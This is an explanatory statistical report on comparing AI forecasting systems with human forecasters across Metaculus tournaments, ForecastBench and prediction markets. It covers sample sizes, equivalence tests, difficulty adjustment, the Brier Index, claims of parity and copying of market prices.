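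The change between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much too large to be luck. The bot team gained 18.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9.5 to 28. The mix of questions explains little of this gain. If the 2025 bots had faced the 2026 mix, which had a smaller share of multiple-choice questions, their average would have been about −18.7 instead of −20. The evidence that the gap has shrunk is therefore much firmer for the title of Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) than it was for the 2024 title. It is less clear that the gap is "nearly gone", because the confidence interval for the remaining gap still includes a Pro lead of almost 5 points.

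### How many questions a small gap needs

The spring interval extends 3.62 points on either side of the average. Dividing 3.62 by 1.98, the usual multiplier for a 95% interval with 99 questions, gives a standard error of 1.82. Multiplying that by √99 gives a per-question standard deviation of about 18 points, more than fourteen times the average gap.

For an 80% chance of detecting a gap with a two-sided test at the 5% level,

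questions needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / true gap)².

If the true gap is 1.25 points, this comes to about 1,650 shared questions. At 100 questions a season and three seasons a year, Metaculus would need about five and a half years to collect them, and bot makers would have replaced their models many times by then. Even if the Pros answered every question in tournaments the size of the spring one, it would take almost two years. If the true gap is 0.26 points, the number rises to about 38,000 questions.

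With only 99 questions, a true gap of 1.25 points would produce a significant result about one time in ten. A non-significant result was therefore the most likely outcome whether the Pros were slightly better than the bots or equal to them. A season of this size can reliably detect gaps of about 5 points or more, which is why the Pros' large leads in 2025 were clear.

Combining seasons helps only a little. Weighting the spring and summer averages by their precision gives about −1.0, with an interval of roughly −4.1 to 2.1. Combining them also treats two different bot teams as one forecaster.

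These calculations assume that the average is the right summary of the scores. In spring, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each side were equally likely to win each question. The average scores were still close because many of the bots' wins were larger. Winning more questions does not prove greater skill, because a forecaster who leans too far towards the likelier outcome wins most questions but loses heavily on the rest, as in the earthquake example. The Pros may have been slightly better or merely bolder, and the average is sensitive to a few large scores.

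### What it would take to show that they are equal

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with a gap of zero. To show that two forecasters are practically equal, an evaluator has to rule out every gap large enough to matter, and the standard method is an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the evaluator chooses a margin, the largest gap that would make no practical difference. Two separate tests then check whether the bots are worse or better by more than that margin. If the evaluator can reject both possibilities at the 5% level, the two sides count as equivalent. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between minus and plus the margin.

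For spring 2026, the 90% interval runs from about −4.3 to 1.8. The teams would pass with a margin of 5 points but fail with a margin of 2 or even 4. However, 5 points is a lot. A forecaster would lose about that much by randomly saying 35% or 65% about even-odds events. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team in spring, and with a margin of 5, that gap would also count as unimportant.

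Narrower margins require far more questions. If the true gap is zero and scores vary as much as they did in spring, the test needs about 700 questions for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 2 points, and about 2,800 with a margin of 1. If the bots are really 1.25 points worse, which is within the 2-point margin, the test needs about 3,600 questions for the same chance of passing with that margin.

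The summer result is weaker evidence of equality than the spring one, even though its average is nearer zero and its p-value is higher. A high p-value can come from a small gap, a noisy comparison or both. The 90% interval implied by Wilson's figures runs from about −5.6 to 5.0, so the summer result would not show equality even within a margin of 5.

### Ranking individuals

Metaculus could not statistically separate the top ten bots in spring 2026. Their average peer scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, and the typical 95% interval was about 8.5 points wide. The largest difference was between the winner, GreeneiBot2, and mmBot in ninth place. Its p-value would be about 0.04 if the two bots' scores were independent, but ten bots make 45 pairs, so we would expect about two differences that significant by chance. Comparing each pair on the questions both bots answered would be more precise.

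Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their peer scores instead of the average. This stops a bot from winning after a few lucky forecasts, but it also rewards bots for answering more questions. One bot that answered only 51 questions came 41st, although its average would have put it in the top five.

When Metaculus ranked Pros and bots together on the 99 shared questions, Pros took the first nine places. GreeneiBot2 came tenth and a second bot eleventh, both just ahead of the last Pro. In mid-2025 all ten Pros had finished above every bot. The team results were closer than these individual rankings suggest. The best bot alone trailed the Pro team by 4.51 points, while the team of ten bots trailed by 1.25. Combining forecasts probably helps the bots more than the Pros, because the Pros have already shared their reasoning before Metaculus takes the median.

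The Pros' nine places are also not independent evidence, because a discussion that moves all ten Pros towards the right answer would raise all their rankings. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous.

In the summer, the Pros held the top four places and six of the top ten. This may mean individual bots are catching up, but the number of bots had also risen from 173 to 274, which gave more of them a chance to finish high by luck.

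### Larger bot teams did worse

Small teams of bots scored better than large ones. In spring 2026, teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2 against the Pros, compared with −4.51 for the top bot alone. The four-bot team scored best, but the differences among these teams were too small to mean much. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at around 50 bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

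Averaging works when forecasters make different errors that partly cancel. As a team grows, it has to include weaker bots, and a median gives each the same weight as the best. Many bots also use the same few language models and news services, so they share errors that adding more bots does not cancel.

An evaluator can also influence the result by choosing the team size after seeing the scores. In summer 2026, a comparison between the Pros and "the bots" could have produced a near-tie or a defeat by 12 points, depending on how many bots were in the team. In late 2024, Metaculus kept the choice of size separate from the comparison by testing teams of one to ten bots on the questions the Pros did not answer. It now always uses ten.

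### Points that do not come from forecasting skill

Some bots gained points on numeric questions without knowing more about the answer. One question was how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month. The answer had to be a whole number, but Metaculus set up the question as though any value in the range were possible, so ordinary forecasts put some probability on values such as 61.5. Some bots put all their probability on whole numbers, which Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution", and so gave the correct answer a higher probability, whatever it was. The Pros had to draw their forecasts by clicking on a screen, so they could not easily do the same.

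When Metaculus finds such questions, it converts them to a format that allows only whole numbers. A single missed question could still matter when the gap is small, because a gain of 50 points on it would move a 99-question average by 0.5, two fifths of the spring gap. Numeric questions were also the only type on which the bots beat the Pros that season, by an average of 3.5 points over 21 questions. There is no evidence that spikes produced this lead, and 21 questions is a very small sample. The bots trailed by about 2.8 points on the 72 yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

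Under another rule, if a bot puts almost no probability within a numeric question's allowed range, the system rejects the forecast instead of giving it an enormous penalty. The Pros' screen also prevents such forecasts, so the rule treats both sides alike. But the scores then barely reflect how often a bot makes absurd errors, which would still matter to someone relying on it outside the tournament.

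All the questions in a season resolve within a few months, so even a perfectly measured tie would apply only to short-term forecasts.

### Bots in the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a separate tournament in which bots compete with the site's ordinary users. In early 2025 a simple Metaculus bot using OpenAI's o1 model came 25th out of 617, in the top 5%. Metaculus warned that this did not necessarily make it a better forecaster than 95% of the entrants. Many people answer only a few questions, while a bot can answer all of them and collect points on each. In the spring 2026 cup, another Metaculus bot came 33rd out of 1,130. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

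Preseen finished third in that cup, behind two humans. Alexander concluded from this that humans and AIs were in a "statistical dead heat", because luck plays such a large part. With only about fifty questions, the order of the top three is weak evidence that humans are better, but also weak evidence that the two are equal. The bots' lead in the unfinished summer cup was just as fragile. On the leaderboard that de Neufville published, the top bot led the second-placed human by 661 points to 621, and a single surprising result can be worth more than that 40-point gap.

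## ForecastBench: AI against superforecasters who answered different questions

Metaculus can compare its bots and Pros directly because they answer the same questions, but it gets only about 100 such questions a season. AI systems have answered thousands of questions on ForecastBench, a benchmark the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2024, but the comparison with humans is less direct. Its 39 superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, answered one set of questions in July 2024, and current AI systems answer different ones. In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity with the superforecasters. The data support only the weaker claim that the benchmark can no longer distinguish the best systems from the superforecasters.

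### How the benchmark gets so many outcomes

Every two weeks the institute publishes 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are market questions, which come from the forecasting sites Polymarket, Metaculus, Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in templates from public data on conflicts, economies, share prices and Wikipedia pages. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, give examples from September 2025. One market question was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030, and one dataset question was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a coming 30-day period than its average over the previous year.

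The dataset questions supply most of the outcomes. For each one, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) asks for separate forecasts at up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead, so a single question starts producing results within days. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) sampled 200 questions of each type from two rounds, and the market questions yielded 200 outcomes while the dataset questions yielded 591.

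Those 591 outcomes carry less information than 591 independent ones would, because a country with more riots after 30 days will often still have more after 90. The superforecasters' record has the same weakness, because the 521 dataset outcomes it included by August 2026 came from only about 110 questions. If the paired differences within a question had a correlation of 0.5, the 521 outcomes would carry as much information as about 180 independent ones. The true figure could be lower still, since a fall in the stock market affects every share-price question due that week.

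Dataset questions provide plentiful outcomes, but they are less relevant to forecasting events such as a coup or a new treaty. They usually ask whether some number will go up, and a forecaster can do well by knowing how often such numbers have gone up before, which helps much less with those events. The institute partly corrects for this by giving the dataset and market halves equal weight, but doing so loses much of the precision that the many dataset outcomes provide. The superforecasters had only 57 resolved market questions in August 2026, so each one counted about nine times as much as a dataset outcome.

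*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) takes its questions from simulated worlds, which can supply answers without waiting for real events. Its main run put 4,655 yes-or-no questions to 30 models. A later paper with the same short title, *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), found that the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones but leaves individual models' ranks uncertain, because the gaps between models are often about as large as the confidence intervals.

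### Comparing forecasters who share no questions

The institute first ranked everyone by plain Brier score, which was fair in 2024 because humans and models answered the same 200 questions. The superforecasters beat the best model that year with a p-value of 0.01. Later models answered new questions, which made the ranking unfair because scores depend far more on the question than on the forecaster. In Murphy's analysis, question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in scores. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), which compared seven models, attributed 85.2% of the variance to the question and 0.5% to the model.

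The institute's remedy for dataset questions is to estimate difficulty and skill together. It assumes that

Brier score = forecaster effect + question effect + noise,

and finds the effects that best fit all the scores at once. It then computes

adjusted score = Brier score − question effect + average question effect.

Suppose the superforecasters answered questions A and B in 2024, a new model answered C and D in 2026, and an older model answered all four. The scores below are invented and contain no noise.

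| Forecaster | A | B | C | D | Plain Brier score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | 0.20 | – | – | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Older model | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| New model | – | – | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The superforecasters come out 0.02 ahead of the new model when each is compared with the older model on the same questions. The superforecasters beat the older model by 0.06, and the new model beat it by 0.04. The new model's plain score is a third of the superforecasters' (lower is better), but the superforecasters' 2024 questions were much harder, judging by the older model's averages of 0.21 on A and B and 0.09 on C and D.

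The result depends on the older model being equally good in both years. If its knowledge had gone out of date by 2026 and worsened its score by 0.03, questions C and D would look harder than they were, and the superforecasters' true lead would be 0.05. To limit this problem, the institute stops using a model to estimate difficulty once the model is more than a year past its training cutoff.

Under that rule, a model that answered alongside the superforecasters in July 2024 drops out by July 2025, so no single model connects them to the systems of 2026. The comparison instead relies on a chain of models, each overlapping with the next. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model released in February 2025, shared no questions with the superforecasters and that their comparison was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models". Errors build up along such a chain. If it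 had four independent links, each with a standard error of 0.005, the total standard error would be 0.01, half of the superforecasters' 0.02 lead over GPT-4.5 in October 2025.

For market questions on the main leaderboard, the institute skips the estimation and subtracts the market price's own Brier score.

### How well the adjustment works

The institute tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reports the results as rank correlations, where 1 means that a score puts all the forecasters in the correct order:

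| Score | Rank correlation with true skill |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score | 0.78 |
| Plain Brier score | 0.64 |

The simulation is good evidence that the adjustment beats the alternatives for ranking a large field, but weaker evidence about the top of the leaderboard, because a ranking can correlate at 0.91 with the true one and still have its first few places in the wrong order. It also cannot show whether the real models that link 2024 to 2026 kept the same level of skill.

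A similar limit applies to the 50 days that a new system must wait before it appears on the main leaderboard. The institute chose this period because rankings on market questions had largely settled by then, at a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9. Fifty days is therefore enough to tell whether a system is roughly good, but Dominus reports that around 30% of the systems in the top quarter later dropped out of it.

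When two systems have answered some of the same questions, comparing them on only those questions prevents differences in difficulty from skewing the result. Murphy's own forecasting system averaged 73.3 on the institute's 100-point scale over two rounds, compared with 70.5 for Grok 4.20, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had entered only the first round, which was harder. On the questions both had answered, the gap halved to 1.4 points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.51). The superforecasters and the 2026 systems can't be compared this way because they have no questions in common.

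### The Brier Index

The 100-point scale dates from March 2026. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, argued that few people can say what a Brier score of 0.086 means, and proposed

Brier Index = (1 − √average Brier score) × 100.

A perfect forecaster scores 100 on the index, and one who always says 50% scores 50. The superforecasters' score of 0.086 became 70.6, and the best AI systems' 0.103 became 67.9. A forecaster who favours the correct outcome on every question, but gives it only a 51% chance, scores 51, so the index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster got right.

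The original post described the index as strictly proper, like the Brier score it is based on. The Forecasting Research Institute published a correction after a reader pointed out the error. For a single question, the index is 100 minus the distance, in percentage points, between the forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so expects an index of 58 (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30), but saying 100% raises that to 70. This happens because the index uses the square root of the Brier score, which penalises large errors less heavily relative to small ones.

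This hardly matters in practice when there are hundreds of independent questions. The institute averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, and the average over that many questions stays close to its expected value. The forecasts that give the best expected Brier score therefore also give very nearly the best expected index.

Murphy notes that rankings can also depend on whether a system's market and dataset Brier scores are averaged before or after conversion to the index. The leaderboard's figures are consistent with averaging before conversion. In April 2026 the superforecasters' index was 63.9 on dataset questions and 80.3 on market questions. Those two figures average 72.1, but the overall index was 70.9, which matches averaging the Brier scores first.

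#### A parity date that moved with the scale

The institute had been projecting when AI would match the superforecasters by drawing a straight line through the scores of successive record-holding models. Switching from the Brier score to the Brier Index moved the projected date from March 2027 to May 2027, even though the data were the same.

This is because equal changes in Brier score produce unequal changes in the index. Improving from 0.20 to 0.18 adds 2.3 index points, while improving from 0.10 to 0.08 adds 3.3. Steady progress in Brier score therefore speeds up on the index, and a straight line fitted to the index doesn't capture that acceleration. Kučinskas and colleagues say they have no strong evidence about which scale shows more linear progress.

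Two months is small next to the other uncertainties. The 95% interval for the May 2027 date ran from April 2026 to May 2028, and it covered only uncertainty in the fit of the line, not the chance that progress would stop being linear. In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues had projected parity in March 2026 on market questions, June 2026 on dataset questions and November 2026 overall. The overall date was the latest, presumably because it required one model to do well on both types of question, and different models led on each.

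#### An index that fell while the forecasts stayed the same

The index can also change without any new forecasts. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts dated from 2024. Dominus traced the fall to the average question difficulty, which the adjustment adds back to every score. That average rose by 37% as more questions resolved. The rise lowered everyone's index, so the ranking did not change, but index values from different months are not comparable.

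### The parity announcement

In April 2026 the leaderboard still rated the superforecasters above all the top AI systems. Three months later the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from them. The best of these came from Cassi AI, a forecasting company. Its system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

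The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These values are all far too high to rule out equal accuracy. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no identified system had done before.

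As with the FutureEval results, high p-values may only reflect a noisy comparison, and here most of the noise comes from the superforecasters' score. In April their overall score had a 95% interval from 69.2 to 72.7. Even if an AI system's score were known exactly and the difficulty adjustment added no error, an equivalence test could not pass with a margin below about 1.5 index points. The best AI systems gained 2.4 points between October 2024 and October 2025, so the human baseline is too imprecise to detect a gap equal to roughly seven months of progress at that rate.

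That interval can narrow only as the superforecasters' remaining forecasts resolve, however many forecasts AI systems add. In August 2026, only 33 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions were still open, and Cassi led them on market questions by one point, 76.6 to 75.6. In April, with 56 questions resolved, the interval for the superforecasters' market score alone was nearly ten points wide.

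The institute listed most of these problems itself. It wrote that its extrapolation from 2024 "grows less reliable over time", that results might shift as more questions resolve, and that the overlapping intervals were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) omits these qualifications and cites the announcement as evidence that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance". The Pros' latest lead in Metaculus's live comparison was also too small to be significant, which is consistent with the institute's more careful reading.

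### Good Judgment's objections

The sharpest criticism came from Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has a commercial interest in the result. In *Not So Fast*, published about a week after the announcement, the company objected that the institute was comparing improving machines with "a frozen human baseline".

A fixed baseline can be fair, and matching the superforecasters of July 2024 would be a real achievement. But the announcement's title left out the date, which matters because superforecasters may have improved since then, partly by using AI. Comparing new models with the 2024 forecasters also requires a long chain of models, which adds error that a fresh comparison would avoid.

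Good Judgment also argues, in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, that the 2024 exercise did not show superforecasters at their best because they had to answer a large number of questions under severe time pressure and without teams. It adds that each question had about eight forecasters, while a basic commercial order would have at least 16. About halfway through the nine days, though, participants could see one another's forecasts and reasoning and discuss each question. They could not update their forecasts over the following months as a client's team would, but the AI systems don't update theirs either.

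A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that the comparison favours the humans, because it sets a single model against the median forecast of a group, and a median usually beats most of the group's members. This objection had more force in 2025 than it does against Cassi's system, which combines models.

#### Many entries and one human score

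In a survey that the institute ran in early 2026, some superforecasters also complained about how many AI systems it tests. The institute tests several every two weeks, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one respondent's warning that "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". By August, Dominus counted 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. The institute's p-values do not correct for the winner's curse, the tendency of the top entry in a large field to owe part of its score to luck.

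In July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the institute's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions and ranks systems after about ten days. Chance could still help explain why so many systems ranked higher, because their results are far from independent. Three came from one company, Torchcast, and all 17 were compared with the same human score. If the superforecasters were unlucky with their questions in 2024, every AI system benefits.

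Early rankings have also reversed before. Good Judgment notes that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but three had fallen below them by mid-April as more questions resolved. The institute says its own analysis found early rankings to be robust. That is probably true of the broad order, but much less true of whether a system scores above or below a particular threshold, such as the superforecasters' score.

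#### Questions that suit machines

The dataset questions are the easiest to criticise. Good Judgment says they favour systems that can look up long data series quickly, and developers can now study question templates that the superforecasters first saw in 2024. The institute largely agrees with the first point, which is why it emphasised Cassi's result on market questions. It also planned new dataset questions for autumn 2026.

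Good Judgment replies that many market questions are "dataset questions in market clothing". Its examples are whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The July question is a fair example, because temperature records and readings from the first weeks of the month make the answer much easier to predict. The Messi question is less convincing, because being able to look up the result in a sports database afterwards doesn't make it easy to predict.

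Scoring the geopolitical questions separately would better test whether superforecasters keep an advantage on them, but there are only 57 resolved market questions across all subjects, so the subset would be too small to show much. Good Judgment says it has not found language models equal to superforecasters in its client work, but concedes that this sample is small too. It also suspects that leading systems rely on market prices, which is a separate problem from how they compare with people.

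### The new superforecaster round

The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. If the AI systems answer the same questions on the same day, the institute can use paired differences without the chain of models. Good Judgment expects another one-off exercise to "merely reset the clock" and would prefer a continuing contest with updated forecasts and questions chosen by real decision-makers.

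In a new round, the questions that matter most to both sides would also take time to resolve. About a third of the 90 market questions that the superforecasters answered in July 2024 were still unresolved two years later.

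## Beating the market price: ForecastBench market questions and trading returns

A program that only copied the market price would have matched or beaten about three quarters of the systems on ForecastBench's market questions in August 2026. The benchmark supplies that price with each question, so a good score may reflect the market's accuracy more than the system's skill. A system's edge, meaning how much better it scores than the price it was shown, is more informative. Most systems have a negative edge, and the evidence for the few positive ones is weak. Trading profits can also measure an edge, but it can take thousands of bets to distinguish a modest edge from luck.

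### Why copying scores well

About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If the price is 97% and the event happens, a forecaster who copied the price gets a near-perfect Brier score of 0.0009 without knowing anything about the event.

In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 led all models on market questions, ahead of several newer ones. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. They concluded that copying the price works because markets are accurate, but "reveals little about underlying capabilities". A system that relies on the price will be of little use on a question that no market covers.

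A system that copies the shown market price could do better by looking up the current one, because the shown price is already ten days old when forecasts are due. Across 3,175 resolved questions, Dominus found a Brier score of 0.0843 for the shown price and 0.0767 for the price on the due date.

The superforecasters saw market prices too, and some used them. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

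### Subtracting the price's score

The simplest measure of edge is

edge = price's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score.

Suppose three systems answer the same questions, and the market price scores 0.100 on them. The first system scores 0.090, the second copies the price and scores 0.100, and the third scores 0.120. Their edges are 0.010, 0 and −0.020. Ranking by edge gives the same order as ranking by score, because each system's score is subtracted from the same number. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) proves this and confirms it on 25 rounds of ForecastBench data.

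Subtracting the price's score is still useful because it sets zero at the market's performance, which shows that the third system would have done better by copying the price. But if every system is worse than the price, the top-ranked one may simply have copied it most closely, and a ranking by edge won't show this. The subtraction can change the order only when systems answered different questions, because the price's score then adjusts for difficulty.

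A system that forecasts less accurately than the market price can also still add information that the price lacks. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches the web, makes several independent forecasts and reconciles them. In a backtest on 1,610 heavily traded markets, without access to the prices, the system had a Brier score of 0.126, against 0.111 for the price. A weighted average of the two, with about one third of the weight on the system and two thirds on the price, scored 0.106, better than either alone. With these weights, a system forecast of 90% and a price of 60% would give a combined forecast of 70%.

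Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, applied a similar test to ForecastBench. It measured how much the log score improves when a model's forecast is added to the market price. The standard models that the benchmark reruns every round improved the score by an average of about 0.001 per question, and this improvement did not grow between 2024 and 2026. The superforecasters improved it by about 0.09, but that figure comes from a single round with only 56 market questions. Outside developers' systems that do their own research seemed to add slightly more than the standard models, but Vaticinus Research calls that signal fragile.

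### The copier line

Dominus proposed drawing a "copier line" on the leaderboard at the score a forecaster would get by submitting the shown price unchanged. It takes two steps to calculate. ForecastBench scores market questions relative to the price on the due date, so a copy of that price has an adjusted score of zero. Adding back the average question difficulty, 0.0769 in August 2026, and converting to the Brier Index gives

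(1 − √0.0769) × 100 = 72.3.

The shown price is older and its Brier score is 0.0076 worse, which lowers the index to 70.9.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Copy of the due-date price | 72.3 |
| Copy of the shown price | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own models, given the price | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's own models, not given the price | 51.5 |

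The last two rows are medians from an experiment built into the benchmark, in which the Forecasting Research Institute runs its own models twice on identical questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Across 2,916 matched pairs in 30 runs, seeing the price improved scores by a median of about 16 index points. The models did barely better than always answering 50% when they couldn't see the price, and even when they could, they did worse than if they had repeated the price as their forecast.

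Access to the market price helps less when a system can search for news. On an earlier set of ForecastBench market questions, adding the price improved the AIA Forecaster's Brier score from 0.085 to 0.075, while the price alone scored 0.096.

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 were at or below the copier line. The other 69 don't necessarily have an edge, since some would be above the line by luck. One anonymous system's forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price 67% of the time. This doesn't prove that it copied the price, because an independent forecaster with good information will also often say 1% when the price is 1%.

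### Testing 527 entries at once

Dominus then tested each entry separately, using 423,396 resolved market forecasts. For each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, Dominus resampled the questions 2,000 times to see how much the average edge varied. The 95% interval lay entirely on the losing side for 437 entries and entirely on the winning side for two.

Chance could explain why two of the 527 entries significantly beat the market price. If all 527 were exactly as good as the price, about 13 would appear significantly better by chance, because a 95% interval lies wholly above zero 2.5% of the time. The 437 entries that did clearly worse had almost no chance of a lucky win, but chance alone would produce about two winners among the other 90.

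The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure makes this reasoning systematic. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results it accepts. Dominus set the limit at 5%. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with

k × 0.05 / 527.

It finds the last position at which the p-value is within this limit, then accepts that result and every one before it.

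No entry passed. The smallest p-value among possible winners was 0.004, against a limit of 0.000095. The next two were 0.017 and 0.035, against limits of 0.00019 and 0.00028. A p-value of 0.004 would have passed only if at least 43 entries had p-values that low.

Among the losers, the procedure accepted 442 entries, five more than the uncorrected test. It accepted more because its limit rises with each position and reaches 0.042 at the 442nd, while the uncorrected test used 0.025. With so many strong results, the procedure can accept a few weaker ones. On average, at most about 22 of the 442 should be false alarms.

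The finding that no system beat the market price is weaker than it sounds, because the test could not have detected a single outstanding forecaster. With 2,000 resamples, the smallest possible p-value was 0.0005, and at least six systems would have had to reach it for any to pass. This limit didn't change the result, since the observed p-value of 0.004 was far too large anyway.

Dominus writes that 442 entries scored worse than the price they were shown, but the number that were significantly worse than that price is probably lower. The test used ForecastBench's adjusted scores, which compare each forecast with the more recent due-date price. An exact copy of the shown price would score 0.0076 worse than the due-date price, and over enough questions that difference would count as significant.

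#### Cassi and the superforecasters

Only Cassi's system and the superforecaster median passed the uncorrected test. Cassi's Brier score was 0.0220 better than the due-date price's, with a 95% interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions against 0.1003 for the price, a lead of 0.0173 with an interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354 (p = 0.017). The due-date price is more recent than the price forecasters were shown, so both entries probably beat the shown price by more.

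Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should be tested without correcting for multiple comparisons, because other people had already singled them out. The Forecasting Research Institute named Cassi in its parity announcement, and Good Judgment's reply defended the superforecasters. Correcting for 527 tests makes sense when an analyst searches 527 entries for a winner, but it is too strict for a hypothesis fixed beforehand.

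This argument works well for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's main human comparison from the start, but less well for Cassi. The institute had already singled out Cassi's system from hundreds of entries because it ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and the August test included the outcomes that produced that ranking. Testing Cassi on questions that resolved after the July announcement would avoid this problem.

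The superforecasters' lead may partly reflect the particular questions they answered. Forecasters generally do better relative to the market when the price is near 50%, so a set with many uncertain questions might inflate their lead. Dominus reweighted the questions to match the full pool, and the lead barely changed, from 0.0173 to 0.0179. The larger concern is still that all 57 questions come from a single round.

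### Other tests against the market

The AIA Forecaster's developers also ran a live test, which rules out leaked answers. For a week in August 2025, they collected the system's forecasts on open markets, hiding the prices and blocking the main prediction-market websites. By 26 August, 64 markets had closed. On those, the system's Brier score was 0.1002 and the market's was 0.1111. The developers say 64 markets are too few to tell the two apart.

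The 64 closed markets were too few to confirm the system's lead of 0.011 over the market. On 1,750 markets that were still open, its forecasts typically differed from the price by about 0.23. If the closed markets were similar, luck could give the difference in average scores a standard deviation of up to 0.23/√64, or about 0.029, which is well over twice the lead. By this rough calculation, confirming a lead that small could take about 1,800 resolved markets. The system lost to the market by 0.015 in the much larger backtest, which is better evidence about which was more accurate, especially since any leaked answers would have helped the system.

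The developers also scored forecasts on open markets, using current prices instead of outcomes. With web search, the average squared distance between the system's forecasts and the market prices fell from 0.091 to 0.052. This is reasonable evidence that search helps a system that can't see prices. But this measure can't show that a system beats the market, because copying the price exactly would give the best possible score, zero.

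Murphy's Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF) searches for evidence in steps, recording a probability and a summary of its findings after each one. In an April 2026 backtest on 400 ForecastBench questions, BLF beat a baseline that needs no language model by a statistically significant 3.4 points on the Brier Index. The baseline used the market price for the 200 market questions and historical frequencies for the 200 dataset questions, so this overall lead doesn't by itself show that BLF beat the market.

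Most of the evidence for that lead comes from the dataset questions, which have no market price and on which BLF was 4.5 points ahead. On market questions its lead was 2.3 points and not significant. It was 0.1 points behind the price in one round of 100 questions and 5.1 ahead in the next. The significance test also treated outcomes at different dates for the same dataset question as independent, so the overall result is less certain than it looks. BLF saw the market price, so the backtest suggests that a good system can use the price without losing accuracy, but it isn't evidence that it can beat the price.

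Good Judgment summarises a narrower Financial Times comparison on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. In a backtest starting in November 2024, an AI system did about as well as the market. The system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for one forecast, and we would expect a system that copies the market to match its performance. Good Judgment contrasts this with its superforecasters, who were 100% sure of a cut in September 2025 when the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but going from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score on one question by only 0.0064. The Fed makes about eight such decisions a year, so it would take a long time to show an edge this way.

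### Turning forecasts into bets

If a system really knows more than the market, it should be able to make money. Prophet Arena, a live benchmark that Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, introduced, measures this with an average return. It takes each model's forecasts and places an imaginary $1 bet in every market. With a forecast of p, and prices q(Yes) and q(No) for the two contracts, the rule is:

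buy Yes if p/q(Yes) ≥ (1 − p)/q(No); otherwise buy No.

At a price of 20 cents, $1 buys five Yes contracts, so the bet returns $5 if the event happens. The average return is the total payout divided by the number of bets, and 1 is break-even.

When the two prices add up to $1, the rule reduces to buying Yes if the forecast is at or above the price and No if it is below. The distance between them makes no difference. Suppose the price is 50 cents and the true probability is 60%:

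| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Contract bought | Expected return per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.252 | No | 0.80 |
| 51% | 0.248 | Yes | 1.20 |
| 60% | 0.240 | Yes | 1.20 |
| 95% | 0.363 | Yes | 1.20 |

The forecasts of 49% and 51% are almost equally accurate, but one loses money and the other makes it. The 95% forecast has a worse Brier score than a coin flip but earns as much as the perfect forecast. Average return therefore measures how often, and at what prices, a model is on the right side of the market, and gives the model no incentive to report an honest probability.

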